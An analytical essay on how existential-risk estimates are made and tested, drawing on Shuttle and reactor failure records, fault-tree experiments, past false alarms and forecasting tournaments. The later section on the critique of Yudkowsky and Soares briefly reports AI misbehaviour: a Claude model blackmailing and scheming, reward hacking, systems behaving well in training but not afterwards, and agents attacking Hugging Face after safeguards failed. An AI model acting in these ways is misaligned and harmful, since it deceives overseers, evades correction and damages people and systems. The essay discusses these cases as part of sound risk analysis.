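Existential risk estimates cannot avoid the problem by using ratios. A ratio could support the claim that AI is a hundred times more dangerous than nuclear war, but not the claim that the total risk is one in six. The row for unforeseen risks is itself the catch-all, so any ratio used to estimate that row must include it. Humanity's survival so far is evidence against an unnamed hazard that has been around since 1950, but not against one that depends on technology nobody has built. The hypothesis that an unforeseen hazard exists covers both cases but does not specify their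 relative probabilities.

One response is to replace the single number with a range. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that many philosophers would allow a set or an interval of probabilities when uncertainty is very wide. For unforeseen risks, a reasonable interval might run from close to zero to well above Ord's 1 in 30. A range would describe the evidence better, but Ord and Thorstad could still choose opposite ends of it.

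Shimony also thought that people can give unspecified doubts too much weight. In *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, he defends a "tempering condition", which says that any seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of being accepted. He wants people to treat such hypotheses better than frivolous ones or ones that nobody has suggested. He also says that when two investigators disagree because one suspects a bias in how they collected a sample, they can usually settle the matter by checking for that bias. But he thinks scepticism blocks inquiry if "possible but unspecified biases" count against every check.

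Thorstad could use this against anyone who answers each clearance by saying that the researchers may have missed something. On Shimony's view, that doubt should count for more when someone can say what the researchers might have missed, because others can then check. The formula for model uncertainty gives the doubt some weight in either case. Shimony's argument also depends on what science is for. He recommends trusting serious checks because science can lose nothing by it and may gain a great deal, and scientists who trust a bad check can correct the mistake later. Nobody could correct the mistake of clearing a hazard that then killed everyone. So his argument is a good reason to let clearances lower an estimate, but a much weaker reason to let them lower it to zero.

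### When someone thinks of a new hazard

A hazard can leave the catch-all when someone thinks of it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning has no step for this because it assumes that every possibility was on the list from the beginning. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, add a step that splits the old catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the probabilities of the older hypotheses in the same ratios.

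Applying their rule to Ord's table would prevent double counting. Suppose that in 2035 somebody identifies a new hazard and gives it a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity. If it belongs in the unforeseen row, that row should shrink from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 43, and the total should not change. A discovery should raise the total only if it is worse than the row had allowed for. If people keep adding newly discovered hazards without reducing the unforeseen row, the total will rise even if the world is no more dangerous than they first thought.

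Their method loses a guarantee of standard Bayesian reasoning, that someone whose list includes the true hypothesis will come to believe it as the data accumulate. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the guarantee is lost and revises the method to restore a version of it. The loss matters less for existential risk than for science, because a long-run guarantee is of little use when nobody would be left to observe an extinction.

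The requirement to keep old ratios fixed causes more trouble. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson deny that rationality requires it in general. Nuclear winter illustrates why. Someone in 1975 might have thought nuclear war and a natural pandemic equally likely to end civilisation. Then a friend suggests that smoke from burning cities could block the sun for years. Even before anyone tests the suggestion, it makes nuclear war seem more likely than a pandemic to end civilisation. Asteroid strikes and large eruptions also seem more dangerous, because they darken the sky too. The friend has pointed out a mechanism shared by three hazards already on the list, so the ratios between those three and the pandemic should change.

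The rule also gives almost no guidance for some discoveries. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes an extended form of Bayesian updating that keeps the relative likelihoods of old possibilities wherever the evidence does not contradict them. The paper shows that this condition becomes trivial when someone discovers a whole new dimension of possibilities, and so places almost no limits on what the person may believe next. A new type of virus would fit into the categories people already use, but radioactivity would not have fit into those of a physicist in 1890. The unforeseen row is meant to cover both kinds of discovery, and the row's defenders usually have in mind the second kind, where the rule fails.

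A more ambitious solution, set out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), is to start with a class wide enough to contain every reasonable hypothesis, so that none is ever new. Each hypothesis H gets the prior 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts out about a thousand times less probable, which penalises stories made up to fit the facts. This solves the problem in theory, but no general method can calculate K, and to get a figure for Ord's row somebody would have to add up the priors of all the lethal hypotheses that nobody has written down.

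In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) say they think the central limitation of risk analysis for advanced AI is that analysts cannot fully list the possible catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities. People also tend to infer future risks only from past ones, which they call the Lucretius problem. To address these problems, they propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios and combine them with quantitative analysis.

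A search like that could give the catch-all something it otherwise lacks, a likelihood that somebody can estimate. Suppose a search would find any lethal hazard 80% of the time, and it finds none. Someone who began at Ord's 1 in 30 should then move to

(0.033 × 0.2) / (0.033 × 0.2 + 0.967) = 0.007,

or about 1 in 146. The 80% would be hard to justify, though, and for hazards that need technology nobody has invented the true figure may be close to zero.

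## How often past analyses missed the cause, and how often fears came to nothing

Nobody knows how often a search for extinction risks would miss one, because humanity has never gone extinct. Engineers have better records, because they have calculated the chance that a spacecraft or reactor would fail, then compared the calculation with what happened over years of operation. Ord's defenders can cite those records as evidence that careful people overlook causes. Thorstad cites catastrophes that people feared but that never happened.

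### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA staff's estimates of the odds of losing a Shuttle in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. Working engineers put the odds at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put them at 1 in 100,000, which would mean that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

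Past flights did not support the managers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two of these rockets. NASA officials replied that the figures came from uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

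Challenger was lost because hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in one of its solid rockets. NASA knew that gas had eroded such seals on earlier flights. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of a radius into the seal. In a test, a seal had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the seals were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

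*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) later estimated the danger of the earlier flights using NASA's most complete risk model and thirty years of flight experience. collectSPACE, a space history website, reported NASA's retrospective odds as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's. By these odds, the engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of about 10, and the managers by a factor of about 10,000. The odds may be somewhat too high, because they imply that NASA had only about a 7% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the accident, and because a model built after two disasters may give too much weight to their causes.

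Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, worked out how much of the risk a careful analyst would have missed at the time. They began with the retrospective model, which includes what NASA learned from Challenger and from Columbia, the Shuttle lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank punctured its wing. They then lowered the probabilities of the two kinds of accident to what they were after NASA had dealt with them. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times the risk in the version with the lowered probabilities. Before the 87th flight, when NASA had fixed the seals but not the foam, it was about three times.

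If the full risk before Challenger was 1 in 10, an analyst who missed both causes would still have estimated about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Missed causes therefore explain a factor of five in the managers' error, and the rest came from setting aside evidence that NASA already had. The famous gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is better evidence of institutions' desire to believe in their own machines than of the limits of analysis.

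"Missed" is also not quite the right word, because engineers had seen the eroded seals. Benjamin and colleagues class both disasters as underappreciated risks, meaning that somebody could have listed them but nobody gave them enough weight. The Shuttle is good evidence that analysts underrate hazards they know about, but weaker evidence for Ord's unforeseen row, which covers hazards nobody has thought of. The factor of five may still leave out some risk, because the later model may also lack flaws that never happened to destroy a Shuttle in 135 flights.

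Feynman tried to estimate the risk from causes that nobody had found. The Shuttle's main engines had run for a total of about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had probably solved many of these problems but could not be sure they had found them all, so Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he estimated the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers put the total risk of engine failure at 1 in 100,000.

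A similar estimate for humanity would need a record of earlier surprises. The hazards missing from Ord's imagined list of 1930 are part of such a record, since several new dangers appeared within a few decades. But each of Feynman's 16 surprises was a serious failure, while none of humanity's has been an existential catastrophe. The record can therefore suggest how often new hazards appear, but not what share of them lead to existential catastrophe.

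### Other rockets and nuclear reactors

Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of the world's 4,378 space launches failed, or about 1 in 11. This was enough failures for Benjamin and colleagues to track how each rocket family's failure rate fell from its first flights until it levelled off. They attributed most of the early excess to causes the designers had not recognised. For aircraft parts and army equipment, they compared the failure rates of new and mature systems and halved the ratio to allow for better technology. The table gives the total risk as a multiple of the risk from causes already known.

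| System | Total risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first flights | about 10 times |
| Hydro-mechanical devices, when new | about 6 times |
| Space Shuttle, before the 25th flight | about 5 times |
| Nuclear reactors, worldwide | about 4 times |
| Atlas rockets, first flights | about 3 times |
| US Army equipment, when new | about 3 times |
| Delta rockets, first flights | about equal |

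The Soviet Union developed the Molniya and Soyuz rockets under extreme time pressure. Delta did best because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding the largest allowances where a system uses new technology, goes well beyond what its builders understand, and has managers who care more about cost and deadlines than about safety.

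The reactor figure rests on far fewer accidents. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed analysis of its kind, estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000. They regard only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, and at Chernobyl operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Counting only Fukushima gives a rate of about 1 in 15,000, close to the study's estimate.

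But three accidents are not many. If the 1975 figure had been exactly right for every reactor in the world, the expected number by then would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4%. The study's prediction was also for American reactors, and two of the accidents happened in the Soviet Union and Japan. Benjamin and colleagues add that the first two came within 4,000 reactor-years, which would make the early risk ten times the prediction. That comparison is less reliable, because stopping the count soon after the second accident tends to inflate the rate.

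In 1978, before any of these accidents, a committee that reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was certain that its error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

### From rockets to extinction

Even the largest ratio in the table would not settle the argument between Ord and Thorstad. Thorstad's total is something like 1 in 600. He has not said that this figure leaves out missed causes, but if it left them out entirely, multiplying it by ten would raise it to 1 in 60, and Ord's figure would still be ten times higher.

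The ratios can't be applied to Ord's table either. His unforeseen row adds only about a fifth to the sum of his other rows, whereas Benjamin and colleagues found that missed risks are commonly four or five times the known ones. Four times the sum of Ord's other rows would be a 63% chance of catastrophe from unforeseen causes alone, which hardly anyone believes. The ratios apply to risks calculated entirely from known failures, but Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is a judgement that already allows for much that is unknown.

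The ratios apply mainly to hazards whose risk somebody has calculated, such as asteroid impacts, and it is an open question whether they carry over even to those. Many of a rocket's parts can destroy it by failing, so an overlooked fault has a fair chance of being fatal. To cause extinction, an overlooked hazard would have to reach nearly all of the billions of people spread across several continents. On that view, missed causes would multiply the risk of a disaster much more than the risk of extinction. Defenders can answer that technology may be linking people into something more like one machine, but that is a claim about the future, and the rocket data can't confirm it.

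Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a rocket typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause once it had appeared. According to Hamlin, the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, barely improving over the first 25 flights and falling substantially only after the two disasters had exposed the main dangers. If people usually find such dangers this way, they may learn too late about hazards where the first disaster would be the last. Smaller accidents may give warning of some of these hazards, but warnings don't always prevent a disaster, since the Shuttle's seals had shown problems before Challenger was lost.

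Removing one cause can also add another. To comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon, a gas that harms the ozone layer, when it applied foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. The change was not meant to affect flight safety, but more debris then struck the spacecraft, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the total risk rose by about 80%.

### What people leave out of a list

Analysts usually look for causes with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice missing branches. They described the experiment again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

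College students imagined 100 occasions when a car would not start and estimated how many had each cause. One group saw a tree of causes with six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. One of these trees left out starting, ignition and mischief, and the other left out the battery, fuel and other engine problems. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

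Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of car failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only roughly 16% there. They had moved about a fifth of the missing failures into that category and spread the rest among the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail.

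Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may struggle to think of missing causes, be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, or trust an official-looking diagram to include what matters. The evidence favoured the first two. Both problems could affect Ord's table, since an unnamed hazard is hard to picture and a newly discovered one could fit more than one row.

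The experiment only partly supports the conclusion Ord's defenders would naturally draw, that most people's catch-all is too small. Fischhoff and colleagues compared the students with each other and not with garage records, so the students who saw the full tree may have been the ones who were wrong, if seeing a cause in print made it seem more common than it is. The students were also dividing up failures that had already happened, so their shares had to add up to 100, whereas the risks in Ord's table don't have to add up to any particular total. The second study's finding that shorter lists made failure itself seem less likely is more relevant to total risk.

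Slovic and colleagues attribute many such errors to availability, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. This habit makes unnamed hazards seem too unlikely, as Ord's defenders would expect, but it also makes any hazard seem more likely once people have heard a vivid story about it, whatever the evidence. Much of the case for worrying about AI and engineered pandemics has reached the public through stories. Someone who took the research seriously might raise the estimate for unforeseen risks and lower the two largest estimates for named ones.

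People are also often overconfident. When people in one experiment gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73% of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. These results are a reason to doubt that a published figure is sound, and the formula for model uncertainty puts a number on that doubt. They also suggest that Ord's estimates could be off by more than the factor of three by which he says they could easily be wrong, since experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

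### Alarms about new technology

Pierson raised nanotechnology as a possible failure in effective altruism's record. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that Yudkowsky belonged to a circle of people, influenced by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who feared that tiny self-replicating machines would destroy humanity. By Thorstad's account, Yudkowsky decided that only a superintelligence could prevent this and founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to build one, but later concluded that building one would kill everyone. Thorstad thinks that a series of strong and changing predictions of doom makes a poor track record.

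The delay counts against trusting the same person's confidence again, but it counts less against the original fear, because nobody has built the machines. If a technology is late, a forecast that it would arrive soon was wrong, but a warning about what it would do could still be right. Ord still included nanotechnology among his "other" risks in 2020.

Slovic and colleagues describe an older alarm about recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, researchers publicly warned that newly created organisms might escape, and at first people praised them for it. Then the scenarios grew more frightening, the frightening ones got the most publicity, and many people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Laboratories now use the technique routinely, to make insulin among other things. Critics can fairly call this a false alarm,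 though it began with scientists restraining their own work, so some of the safety that followed may be due to the precautions, as with any warning that people act on.

Pierson also argued for paying attention to such warnings. In 1750, a prediction that people would walk on the Moon or eradicate smallpox would have sounded absurd but been true, though thousands of equally absurd predictions were false. Thorstad replied that someone searching a haystack needs to know how often they would recognise a needle and how often they would mistake hay for one. Suppose one in a thousand alarming claims is true, and a group would recognise it 90% of the time but would also accept 5% of the false ones. Out of a thousand claims, it would accept about 50 false ones and at most one true one, so a claim it accepted would have less than a 2% chance of being true. If it accepted only 0.1% of false claims,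 that chance would rise to almost one half.

Engineering records help show how often analysts overlook a real cause, while the history of alarms helps show how often fears came to nothing. Ord's argument about the scientific establishment in 1930 covers only the real dangers it would have missed, not the imaginary ones it would have included. When Gibert described someone in 1930 who expected new technologies to reshape the world and wanted to prevent the harm, Thorstad pointed out that many wealthy Americans of the time believed in eugenics. He thought it quite plausible that a foundation set up to protect future people would have worked on eugenics.

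Nobody has a good figure for either rate when it comes to extinction. Even the successes are hard to count. COVID-19 confirmed effective altruists' warning that the world should prepare for pandemics, but not their claim that one could end humanity.

### Nuclear war and the missing survivors

Some fears were dismissed after people checked them. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. In the following decades, many people expected radioactive fallout to kill everyone who survived the blasts of a nuclear war, but RAND's team later found this implausible.

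The history of these nuclear fears is awkward for both sides. Someone in 1960 who was sure that fallout would end humanity had the wrong mechanism. But anyone who showed that fallout could not do this, and concluded that humanity would survive a nuclear war, would have overlooked nuclear winter, which nobody had yet described. That conclusion may still have been right, since most researchers now expect some people to survive even a nuclear winter, but the argument for it was incomplete.

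A simple count of failed fears has a different weakness. If one of them had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so the count could only ever show failures. Suppose 100 planets face five hazards, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and on another 100 planets the same hazards are harmless. On about 59 of the dangerous planets, people would survive all five hazards and look back on five false alarms, just as people on the safe planets would.

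It is disputed whether survivors can learn anything from their survival. If they treat it as evidence, then since 59 of the 159 surviving planets are dangerous, they should lower their credence that they live on a dangerous one from 50% to 37%. If they think they could never have observed anything else, their credence should stay at 50%. Either way, five fears that came to nothing are far from proof that the sixth is harmless. Feynman made a related complaint about NASA officials, who took each safe flight as proof that the damaged seals were acceptable. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot should be little comfort to the player.

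Thorstad's argument still holds despite this objection if he relies on the reasons past fears were unfounded rather than on how many came to nothing. Before the first atomic test, physicists had worked out why the air would not burn. Their calculation would have been good evidence regardless of who survived to read it.

### Mammals killed by disease

The record of other species does not have this problem, because people can count the species that died out. Thorstad's one example, an island rat, is presumably Maclear's rat, which lived on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean and disappeared soon after ships brought black rats and their parasites there around 1900.

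The rat's extinction allows a very rough estimate of how often disease wipes out a mammal species. About 6,000 are alive today. If disease has wiped out one since 1500, the rate is about 1 in 30,000 per species per century. Counting only from 1900, when biologists were watching more closely, gives about 1 in 7,500. Ord's estimate for natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000, lies between the two, so this case gives no reason to think his estimate is too high by orders of magnitude.

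The true number of extinctions by disease is probably larger than one, since most species vanished without anyone examining the last animals for disease. But a rat confined to one island is far easier to wipe out than a species that lives on every continent, so the average for mammals probably overstates the danger to people. Nobody knows which of these opposing errors is bigger.

The rate doesn't help assess Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, which is more than 300 times higher, because no mammal in the count faced a disease designed to exterminate it. The closest case is the rabbit in Australia. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus there to kill rabbits, and at first it killed nearly all of those it infected. Then milder strains spread, the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance, and Australia still has many rabbits. But the scientists had taken the virus from nature,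 and they did not redesign it as the rabbits adapted.

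## Whether such estimates can be tested

The records of rockets, mammals and past alarms are substitutes for the obvious test, which is to wait and see whether the catastrophe happens. Critics often call existential risk estimates unfalsifiable, but people use the word for at least four different complaints:

- no observation could contradict the claim;
- one outcome can't refute a probability;
- nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction;
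- the people who make the claim won't say what would change their minds.

### What a century of survival would show

Events could usually prove such a claim false, contrary to the complaint that nothing could. If someone says that AI will kill everyone by 2100 and people are alive in 2101, the claim was false. Claims without a date are harder to refute. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely, and no number of centuries without devastation would disprove it. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" cannot be proved false until somebody builds a superintelligence, although a single survivor would refute it after that.

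Ord made a weaker claim, that the chance of existential catastrophe is one in six. He thought humanity would probably still be thriving in 2120, so that outcome would not refute his estimate. A single day's weather can't test a forecast of a one in six chance of rain either, but people can check whether it rains on about a sixth of the days given that forecast. Ord's estimate covers only one century, so it can't be checked this way.

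A century of survival would be only slight evidence about which estimate is right. If Ord's 1 in 6 and the 1 in 600 suggested by Thorstad's remarks were estimates of the same event, Ord would have given survival an 83.3% chance and Thorstad 99.8%, so survival would favour Thorstad's estimate by a factor of about 1.2. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates would end with 45% confidence in Ord's and 55% in Thorstad's. A catastrophe would favour Ord's estimate by a factor of 100. At constant risk, it would take roughly 2,500 years of survival to favour Thorstad's as strongly.

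After an extinction, nobody would be left to score the estimates. People could only ever observe survival, which favours the lower estimate whichever one is right. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 600 is therefore even harder to discredit by observation than Ord's 1 in 6. Anyone who rejects Ord's estimate because nobody can score it has to reject Thorstad's for the same reason.

Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are a little easier to score. For a study described below, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs experiments on prediction, counted a collapse as unrecoverable if world output or population stayed extremely low for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm such a collapse in time for the result to be useful. The institute avoided part of the problem in another project, which Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened to the public. Its main question was whether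 AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. In theory, a few thousand people could survive such a fall and confirm that it had happened.

Betting has a similar flaw, because someone who bets on doom and wins can't collect. In the comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a sceptic and a worried reader discussed a bet that would avoid this. The sceptic would pay $1,000 upfront, and the worried reader would repay twice as much at the end of 2034, adjusted for the growth of the world's stock markets. A reader who planned to spend the money would break even at a 50% chance that repayment never mattered. The sceptic put the risk of not being repaid for ordinary reasons at about 25%, and so needed at least 1.33 times the stake back. Even at that minimum, only someone who gave doom at least a 25% chance by 2034 could accept the bet. Ord's estimate of one in six over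 a century is far too small to bet on in this way.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Anyone can check today whether people will say what would change their minds. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complained that Yudkowsky and Soares did not do so in their book. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds tools for automating software engineering and hopes eventually to automate all valuable work.

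Barnett and his co-authors ask that a theory about systems trained with current methods predict something about current systems. They agree that asking for evidence of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training with current methods produces motives alien to human ones. Barnett and his co-authors found that the book's main chapter on the subject contains about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens, over 1,400 words about an invented company, and effectively no research.

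The closest thing to data was a list of six cases in the online supplement, including a Claude model that blackmailed and schemed, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users to delusion and suicide. The three critics answer that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, since Hitler was a person, so it fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare.

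Some of the criticism from Barnett and his co-authors conflicts with the word in their title. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. A theory that predicts something people don't see has failed a test, so it was testable. Both criticisms can hold only if the theory's defenders dropped the prediction once it failed. Barnett and his co-authors claim this happened, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then insisted that their theory had allowed for both all along.

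Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone. The comparison leaves out how unusual AI training is. People have met many colleagues, and nobody selected those colleagues by discarding every version that seemed unkind. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that friendly behaviour proves little, but this argument alone doesn't show that the underlying motives are bad.

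People who make such estimates can't count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory without counting good behaviour against it. Suppose the chance of seeing AI systems scheme by 2026 was 90% if the theory was true and 60% if it was false. Someone who initially gave the theory a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 60% if scheming is seen by then, and lower it to 20% if it isn't. The rule applies even if they never write the numbers down, but writing them down beforehand would stop them from changing the numbers later.

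The figure given as 60% in that example can't actually be very small, because other people expected similar failures. One commenter pointed to a 1998 simulation in which a program earned rewards for riding a bicycle towards a target and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. Researchers knew that programs exploit badly designed rewards before Yudkowsky founded his institute, so a new case supports his theory only slightly more than theirs.

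The best reply in the thread is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, because a weak system can't work out that it should behave well during training and differently afterwards. When researchers deliberately produce such behaviour in a weak system, people call it artificial. An argument about a future system can be sound without data from present ones, so the lack of data alone doesn't refute it. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but not to be nearly certain of it. If present systems provide little evidence either way, a very high estimate has to rest entirely on the argument, and each step of the argument could be wrong.

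One such step is the comparison between training an AI and biological evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and his co-authors object that evolution could change only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in a network. They compare training instead to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone thinks it is wrong to charge interest will very probably think so too. A commenter replied that although developers can adjust every connection, they do so by one simple rule, which would easily fit in a genome, and they choose the goals of training largely by trial and error. Experiments on current systems can help to show how well the goals of training predict a system's behaviour in situations far from its training.

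Yudkowsky and Soares also say that engineers get one try, because a solution that works on weak systems must still work on the first system strong enough to win. The critics expect a long middle period in which AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft is and developers can fix problems as they arise. A commenter answered that early humans were smarter than other animals for a long time before they dominated them, but then came to do so quite quickly. The incidents of summer 2026 support both sides a little. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI noticed and responded, which is the kind of correction the critics describe, but its safeguards had already failed outside the laboratory.

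Other readers thought the critics had attacked the wrong version of the argument. One wrote that motives need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligence whose preferences merely differed from humanity's could be disastrous. Another replied that this was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject. Because the broader version assumes less about motives, it is more likely to be true, but fewer observations would count against it.

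In the thread, while discussing his pay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had twice sharply changed the public mission of his institute, MIRI. In 2001, when the plan was to build AI as fast as possible, he told the main donor that making it safe might need work. In the early 2020s he announced that technical research would not succeed in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public. So he does revise his views, at some risk to his funding. But both changes reflected greater worry, and neither shows what would make him less worried.

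Several commenters distrusted the essay because its writers profit from automation. Barnett replied that he had argued against AI pauses since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company, and others pointed out that MIRI's income depends on alarm about AI. These motives are reasons to check each side's claims, but checking does not seem to change how strong the claims about training and evolution are.

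### A tournament that changed few minds

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed to forecast the same events and argue about them. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. The participants included experts on the hazards and "superforecasters", people with strong records on questions that resolve within about two years.

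The institute could not score answers about 2100, so it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. It can measure the second skill now, and it hopes that this skill indicates who is reliable about the distant future. The participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates for every catastrophe. This is weak support for low estimates, because someone can accurately predict the forecasts of a group that is wrong.

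The medians for 2100 were as follows. The experts' figure for AI comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters, like Ord, rank AI as the largest named cause, but the rest of their ranking differs from his. A commenter reported that they put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered pathogens at 0.01%. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about a seventh of theirs. They evidently don't always assign more risk to hazards that are harder to examine.

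The expert sample was also skewed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed for months to argue about existential risk may have been unusually inclined to believe in it.

Money and argument changed few participants' minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a check on their accuracy. They report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. The first finding could also have an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks the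 danger comes from systems that don't exist yet would honestly make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100. The format may also have been poorly suited to changing minds. Participants complained of slow replies, hasty notes and teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames.

Answers also depended on the wording of the question. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of the probability of extinction by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect was smaller in the tournament, since experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

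This result is the best evidence for Thorstad's view that widely scattered forecasts are mostly noise, but noise alone does not make the true risk low. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and each forecaster is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Half would say 10% and half 0.1%. Their average would be about 5%, which is misleading, but the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten would still be 1%. If the true risk were 0.01%, the answers would differ by the same factor around a lower midpoint, so the width of the scatter does not show how high the risk is. Averages do exaggerate, as Thorstad says, but the tournament's headline figures are medians. The wording effect does not show whether percentages push people too high or odds push them too low.

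Someone who decides that the forecasts are mostly noise should return to the estimate they had before seeing them, so the dispute over priors returns. A bias shared by a whole community would not show up as scatter, because its members would agree. The tournament found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Either a general tendency to expect disaster or a general view, right or wrong, about how fragile humanity is would produce that pattern.

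### Looking for questions that split the camps

If the two sides can't score their forecasts for 2100, they might find an earlier event that matters to both and that they disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week attempt to do this in spring 2023. Eleven worried experts, recommended by the staff of the project's funder and other effective altruists, met eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80.

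The worried group's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Few of the changes came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 appeared. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

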